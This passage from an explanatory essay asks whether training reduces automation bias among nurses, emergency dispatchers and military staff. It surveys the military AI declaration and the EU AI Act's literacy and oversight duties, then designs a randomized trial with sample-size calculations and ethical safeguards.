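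These are good reasons to doubt that an hour of instruction would solve the problem, but they don't settle the question, because neither account reports a comparison between trained and untrained participants. Familiarity with AI tools is also a poor substitute for a course in which nurses practise on cases where the red bar is wrong. Almost all the participants were students, and neither account mentions putting them under stress.

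The three researchers developed the method they recommend. An outside review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), called the group's work promising but "not yet definitive", though it appeared before the nursing results. The developers admit that their method is slow and expensive compared with testing an algorithm by itself, and they are writing software and a guide to make it easier.

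A study of training could report nurses' results separately for correct and misleading AI predictions, which would show whether the course had taught them to recognise errors or only made them suspicious of the AI.

### What the rules ask for

Governments are already promoting training without this evidence. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023, calls for states to train military personnel so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" of AI systems and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause covers people who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it, so both the analyst who compiles a target list and the colonel who approves it need the training.

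The declaration isn't legally binding (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, put the number at 47 soon afterwards, and it has since reached nearly 60. Another clause calls for rigorous testing of military AI, but none calls for testing whether the training works. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a session outline for a summit in Seoul, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) noted that people had discussed how to test algorithms at length but had said much less about testing human-machine teams.

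The European Union's AI Act is binding and matters for hospitals and other civilian services, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its general duty to train, in Article 4 on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

That duty recently became weaker. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new texts. Organisations that supply or use AI once had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development" of that literacy. According to the article, they needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. *AI literacy*, guidance from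 the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that the Act requires no standard course or certificate, but advises organisations to keep records and regularly evaluate whether their measures have achieved their aims.

One argument for the looser wording is that nobody knows which course makes people better at rejecting wrong advice, so a law that prescribed one would probably lock in an untested one. But an employer who doesn't have to reach a set level has less reason to measure it.

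The Act has stricter provisions for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* text of July 2026 requires suppliers to provide such a system in a way that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, because a nurse who knows about automation bias can still believe the red bar. Article 14 mentions training only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must normally confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it.

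The July amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and border control. For AI in products like medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Hospitals therefore have almost two years to find out what competent oversight of such a device requires.

Staff can be tested at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "reliance drills", which check whether employees depend too heavily on an AI system, among the measures that researchers have proposed. If hospitals pooled the results of such drills, they would learn how often trained staff accept wrong advice, but not how much the training had changed that rate.

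### A trial that would fill the gap

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random. In a trial with emergency dispatchers, for example, half would take a day of training that combines coping skills with practice on the AI aid's errors. The other half would spend an equally long day with the same instructors on an unrelated subject, so that their attention alone couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

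Some weeks later, the researchers put half of each group under stress and keep the other half calm, again at random. Everyone then handles 20 recorded calls with known outcomes, using a current AI aid. On one of the later calls, the aid gives a plausible but wrong priority. Everyone has the same time limits, so that the effects of stress aren't confused with those of time pressure. The researchers use saliva samples and a short questionnaire to check whether people were actually stressed. People who don't react to the stress should stay in the analysis, since removing them would undo the random assignment.

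How many dispatchers does this take? Suppose 40% of untrained people follow the wrong advice and training would reduce that to 25%. For two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The result is 149. Finding out whether stress changes the effect takes four groups, and many more people in each.

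| What the trial has to detect | Follow wrong advice when calm, untrained and trained | Follow wrong advice under stress, untrained and trained | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training works under stress | Not tested | 40% and 25% | 149 | 298 |
| Stress cancels the benefit of training | 40% and 25% | 40% and 40% | about 316 | about 1,260 |
| Stress halves the benefit of training | 40% and 25% | 40% and 32.5% | about 1,240 | about 4,940 |

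The first row offers the best balance of effort and usefulness. Control room managers mainly need to know whether training helps under stress, and a study can test that by comparing two groups under stress. They don't need to know whether the same course would have helped more without stress.

The assumed 40% is realistic for at least one profession. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had first answered correctly on their own gave up their answer in 35.4% of cases when they received wrong advice (95% confidence interval 21.6% to 49.0%). The rate was 8% when none of the sources cited with the advice seemed to support it, and 65% when at least one did.

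This makes the choice of error crucial for the trial. If the planted advice were so obviously wrong that only 8% of untrained dispatchers followed it, the trial would need over 1,000 people per group to detect the same proportional fall, to 5%. The researchers should first test several errors on other dispatchers, and have some of those dispatchers handle the calls without the aid to learn how many would choose the wrong priority anyway.

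Planting more errors would reduce the number of dispatchers needed. If each dispatcher received ten wrong recommendations, and each person's answers were moderately correlated (0.3), each group would need about 55 people instead of 149. But people who notice one error may start looking for the next, so later cases would partly measure what they learned during the test. A sensible compromise is to analyse the first error separately. The calls on which the aid is right show whether trained dispatchers have begun to reject good advice.

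Six months later, both groups handle new calls. Some calls include the kind of error covered in the course, and others include a kind the dispatchers have never seen. The researchers have to keep a copy of the original AI model for this test because the developer may have replaced it by then. If a quarter of the dispatchers drop out before then, the trial has to start with about 400 to finish with 298.

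### Stress, consent and finding enough professionals

Researchers running a trial of this kind deliberately make participants feel bad. They also deceive them, because dispatchers who knew that the eighteenth call contained a planted error would check it. Researchers can tell participants beforehand that the exercise will be stressful and that some details will be withheld until the end, then explain everything on the same day. Participants must be able to stop at any time without giving a reason.

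Professionals face particular risks in these trials. A recording of a dying child may resemble a call that a dispatcher still dreams about, so participants should be able to exclude certain kinds of call in advance, and a psychologist should be available afterwards. In the armed forces, a volunteer may not feel free to refuse if the commanding officer is in the room. Employers should not see anyone's score, because that would turn the trial into a job assessment that participants had not been told about.

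These protections limit what studies can show, since no ethics committee would approve exposing participants to the terror of a ship under fire. Driskell and Johnston argue that moderate stress is enough for training, but it is less certain that it is enough for testing the training. Studying real emergencies would avoid artificial stress, but planting wrong advice in a real call could kill someone, so researchers would have to wait for the aid to make errors on its own. If the aid is wrong on 2% of calls, collecting 298 errors would take about 14,900 calls, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each call.

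A trial would also have to find 400 dispatchers. Most of the Ohio State group's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. The group reached 462 by connecting enrolment to a course, but only 12 of them were licensed nurses. Control rooms could similarly recruit through the refresher training that their staff already have to take. Half the dispatchers would take the new course this autumn. The other half would serve as the comparison group and take it after the six-month test, so nobody would miss out. Staff who didn't want their results used could still take the course.

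However, a dispatcher who has taken the course may tell a colleague who hasn't about the aid's errors. Assigning whole control rooms to one group or the other would prevent that, but the study would need more people. With 30 people per room whose answers are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), each group would need about 365 people, or 13 control rooms, instead of 149 people. A single service is unlikely to have that many control rooms, so several would have to agree on the same course, AI aid and test.
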